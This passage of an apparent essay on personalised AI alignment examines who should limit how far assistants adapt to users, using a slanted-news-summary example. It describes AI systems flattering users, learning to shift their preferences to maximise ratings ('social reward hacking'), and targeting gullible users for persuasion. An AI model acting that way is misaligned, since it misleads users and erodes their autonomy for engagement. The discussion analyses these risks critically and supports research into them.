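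The reader's view on reflection is harder to predict. If they saw the missing ruling the day before an election, they might be angry that they had not heard of it, or they might say that they follow the courts elsewhere and use the summary to cheer themselves up. Either kind of reader could have made the same 19 choices, so the assistant cannot tell them apart without asking, ideally with an example of what it would leave out.

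Other people have an interest too, because they live with the result of the reader's vote. One slanted summary hardly affects them, but a system that slants summaries for millions of voters might. This objection holds even if every reader, on reflection, is happy to get slanted summaries.

Each standard has a weakness. Users' later choices are easy to measure, but a system can score well on them by flattering people. Appealing to what users would want on reflection lets a developer overrule them by claiming to know what that is, and appealing to other people's interests could justify almost any restriction on what someone reads. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, add that better information settles which values to follow only when people change their minds because they have learned something. If their values change through drift or a new way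 of life, the new values are no better informed than the old ones.

*Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) suggests that training models to satisfy users may predispose them to move toward a user's stance, so a reader may also get one-sided summaries without choosing them.

### Limits that the user cannot override

Two years before the PRISM-X trial, *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) listed what personalisation might do for users and society.

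| | Benefits | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| For the user | Efficiency, usefulness, respect for the user's values, autonomy, companionship | Effort, dependency, reinforced biases, profiling, treating the model as human, loss of privacy |
| For society | Inclusion, representation of diverse views, wider participation, productivity | Unequal access, polarisation, malicious use, lost jobs, environmental costs |

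Many of the risks come from the same features as the benefits. People depend more easily on a more useful model, and they may tell a more empathetic one things they later wish they had kept private. Kirk and colleagues do not rank the risks by likelihood or severity, so their list cannot show whether personalisation does more good than harm. They also do not claim that users would approve of the results on reflection.

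"Personalisation within Bounds" proposes three tiers of control, none of which can override a tier above it. At the top, the law forbids personalising a model to produce material such as incitement to genocide. Below that, each developer sets its own limits on content that is legal but harmful or disputed. One developer might let users align a model with far-left or far-right values, while another permits only centrist positions. Users control whatever remains, such as reading level, style and what the model remembers.

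The middle tier is the weak point of Kirk and colleagues' scheme. A slanted news summary is generally legal, so the developer would decide whether to allow it. Kirk and colleagues object that a few developers and researchers dictate how models behave, yet their scheme gives the disputed cases back to developers, who may decide them partly based on profit. A partial reply is that developers will set different limits, so a dissatisfied user can switch to another developer's model.

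Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, gives reasons to doubt that being able to leave protects users enough. Users cannot inspect a developer's training data or tests, so they cannot check whether an assistant works in their interest, and they come to rely on it as they give it more of their history. Lange concludes that the developer owes them the fiduciary duties a trustee owes a beneficiary, which are loyalty, care, good faith and candour. A developer that lets engagement figures shape how the assistant treats users may breach the duty of loyalty even if no user is harmed. On this view, a developer could still permit the slanted summary, but not in order to keep the reader clicking. The argument does not settle conflicts between users, and it may not cover open-weight models that people run themselves.

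### The case against the average user

Gârbacea goes further than Kirk and colleagues and argues that models should routinely learn individual preferences. She draws partly on Arrow's impossibility theorem, a 1950 result in economics, which proves that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. She uses it only as motivation, because reward models combine scores, not rankings. She argues that every way of pooling preferences favours some people's values over others'. But limits on personalisation do this too, since someone has to combine many people's views to decide what no user may change.

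She also claims that personalisation helps people with minority preferences without making anyone else worse off, and cites gains of 15% to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised language models. But in tests of reward models, the gains on real people's choices were small and some users were worse off. She also proposes that systems estimate their uncertainty about a preference, and ask or act cautiously when it is high, which would limit this harm.

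Her answer to the worry about shared standards is what she calls bounded personalisation. If everyone's model behaves differently, regulators and auditors may find it hard to hold any developer to account. Gârbacea replies that a model can adapt its style to each user and still keep common standards of accuracy and safety. She sorts behaviour into three groups:

- Tone, length, format and level of expertise are free to vary.
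- Value-laden or sensitive topics, and conversations with vulnerable people, may vary with safeguards such as transparency and user control.
- Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection from harm stay the same for everyone, whatever the user prefers.

The groups overlap in practice. Length is in the first group, but Cahyono found that a saved preference for short answers made models drop warnings, which belong in the third. The slanted news summary is a similar case, because each sentence in it is accurate but the omissions mislead. A developer therefore has to test how a harmless-looking preference changes the content of answers and cannot rely on its category alone.

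Gârbacea accepts that a system which keeps confirming someone's views could isolate them in a filter bubble and leave the public with fewer facts in common. She argues that pooled models carry the opposite risk, and cites a study in which heavy use of language models raised the number of essays that stayed neutral on a contested question by nearly 70%. She proposes satisfying preferences as far as possible while maintaining a minimum level of diversity. The reader's summary might then have to include two unfavourable stories in every ten, and the court ruling would probably be one of them. Someone would still have to set that minimum and decide which stories count as unfavourable.

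She adds that many people would prefer not to live in a filter bubble, and that a system could learn this wish along with their other preferences. The diversity rule helps those people get what they want. If a reader has thought about it and still wants only agreeable news, the case for imposing the rule on that reader has to rest on other people's interests.

Manipulation is the hardest objection for Gârbacea to answer. A model with information about someone's values and weaknesses can choose the argument most likely to persuade that person. She agrees, but replies that pushing everyone towards majority preferences is also manipulation, and that the harms of refusing to personalise are certain while the risks of personalising are manageable. The comparison is strained because a model trained on pooled preferences may steer everyone the same way, but it cannot single out the gullible 2% of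 users as the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues did.

It is unclear how much personal information adds to persuasion. In one study that Akbulut and colleagues review, tailoring political arguments to people had a small effect compared with changing the model's size, training or rhetorical strategy. In another, messages matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more influential than generic ones. Better engineering may not remove the risk of persuasion. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), which adapts models to people's values, concludes that the potential for persuasion is inseparable from the ability to personalise. Gârbacea also thinks technical safeguards are insufficient, and calls for independent audits and a right to opt out.

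### When the system changes the preference

The assistant may have helped create the reader's taste for agreeable news. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* why a system might learn to influence people's preferences even if its developer only wants to satisfy them.

Suppose an assistant chooses the news for an initially open-minded reader for two weeks. While open-minded, the reader rates a week of mixed news at 5 and a week of news that confirms their views at 3. A week of confirming news turns the reader into a partisan, who rates confirming news at 10 and mixed news at 2. A week of mixed news makes or keeps the reader open-minded. The total rating for the two weeks depends on whether the open-minded reader's ratings or the partisan's are counted.

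| News in weeks 1 and 2 | Ratings given at the time | Ratings by the original self | Ratings by the final self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, mixed | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Mixed, confirming | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Confirming, mixed | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Confirming, confirming | **13** | 6 | **20** |

A system that maximises the ratings people give at the time will show news that confirms the reader's views in both weeks, losing 2 points in the first week and gaining 5 in the second. This can happen without any intent to manipulate, because training favours whatever earns the higher total. A test on held-out choices from the second week would not detect a problem, since the reader by then really does prefer confirming news.

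Counting only the original self's ratings avoids this, but causes another problem if the reader starts out partisan. Confirming news would then score 20 and mixed news 4, so the system would keep the reader partisan. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. In their example, a therapy chatbot with a personalised reward model learns the preferences of a user who currently approves of his own unhealthy thoughts, then keeps encouraging those thoughts even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Retraining may not help, because by then the user may express the same preference again.

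A system that optimised only for the next week would choose mixed news here, since 5 is more than 3. But a short horizon can also encourage harmful influence. Clickbait brings an immediate benefit and loses trust later, so only a system with a longer horizon would account for that loss.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each one either permits influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious, which they propose, allows a policy only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as having no system. For example, if a person would have read mixed news without the assistant, their original self rejects every plan that includes news that confirms their views, so the assistant may do only what would have happened without it.

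The mathematics cannot distinguish good changes in a person's preferences from bad ones. The numbers in the example of news that confirms a reader's views could equally apply to good piano teaching, where a beginner dislikes practice at first and later loves it. The examples are also deliberately simple, with known ratings and known effects, so they prove that the incentive can exist but not that deployed assistants act on it.

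There is little direct evidence from people. The GATE experiment checked for shifted preferences only in group averages. In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, personalised models changed how people sought advice and shared information. But the trial covered relationship advice and measured things such as closeness and disclosure, so it provides little evidence on whether political preferences or values shift.

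Later work has mostly accepted the problem but disagreed about the remedy. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) extend the problem to emotional attachment and warn of "social reward hacking", in which a system uses social cues to get longer conversations or better ratings at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) points out that a system serving many people could gain by making their preferences more alike, because uniform preferences may be easier to satisfy.

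Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reply that Carroll and colleagues' cautious rule would often recommend doing nothing. Since any system that people use will influence them, they would limit the influence instead of trying to rule it out. Three of their proposed limits bear on the news example:

- The person must not regret the outcome when looking back at the end.
- Preferences must not move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under some baseline.
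- The system must not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate.

The requirement about regret would not protect the reader, because by the end the reader is partisan and rates two weeks of confirming news at 20. The limit on change would protect the reader only if someone picks a suitable baseline and a maximum shift. The requirement about beliefs would help if the summaries left the reader mistaken about the facts, as omitting the ruling might. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that choosing the baseline is a value judgement, and that no intervention is the wrong baseline for someone whose existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination.

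Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a model should aim to meet the standards of a good assistant rather than to satisfy the user's preferences. Those standards include leaving people free to change their values, not manipulating them, and not assuming that a preference from one context applies in another. These standards would rule out both the two-week strategy and much over-personalisation. The dispute would then be over what a good assistant is, which they think society must decide collectively.

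### Who should set the limits

Leaving everything to users has an advantage for atypical users, since no majority has to understand or approve of what they want. But the defaults fit these users worst, so they have the most to correct, and Kirk and colleagues warn that this work could fall mainly on minority communities. User control also does not protect third parties, and it protects users only weakly against influence, because by the second week of the news example the person choosing the settings is already partisan.

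Developers can build limits into the system and adjust them quickly. However, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that the principles used to train models are often decided privately, and that combining raters' judgements can erase minority views. *Beyond a Global Norm* (2026), which compares ways of adapting a model to each person's sensitivity to toxic text, warns that loose limits can help people produce abuse and that strict limits can suppress dialect and reclaimed slurs. A limit based on the average rater could easily be too strict for communities that use such language.

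Personalising within the developer's limits may not close the gap in how well a model serves different users, because shrinkage pulls estimates of people's preferences towards the average, even for people far from it. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, adapting models to users' values improved results even for the values that were hardest to serve, but some values were still served less well than others. Developers should therefore publish results for different groups of users as well as the average.

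A public body could set limits for every company, so that none could win customers by loosening its own. It would also have a better claim than a company to decide what people owe one another. But a majority can choose limits that suit itself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people a decision affects most or, in cases of serious disagreement, all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. Public limits can also be too tight, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* counts favouring society disproportionately over the user as a form of misalignment. Limits on political news are especially difficult to set publicly, because a governing party could influence the official definition of balance.

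Dividing decisions about how far a model should follow a user makes more sense than giving them all to one party. Public rules are best suited to preventing serious harm to others, and users are best suited to deciding matters of style. In the disputed cases in between, a developer's decision is easier to accept if the developer owes users loyalty and has to publish its reasons. Atypical users would still need a way to appeal, because a rule that blocks a reclaimed word, for example, may affect too few people to change a company's sales or the result of an election.
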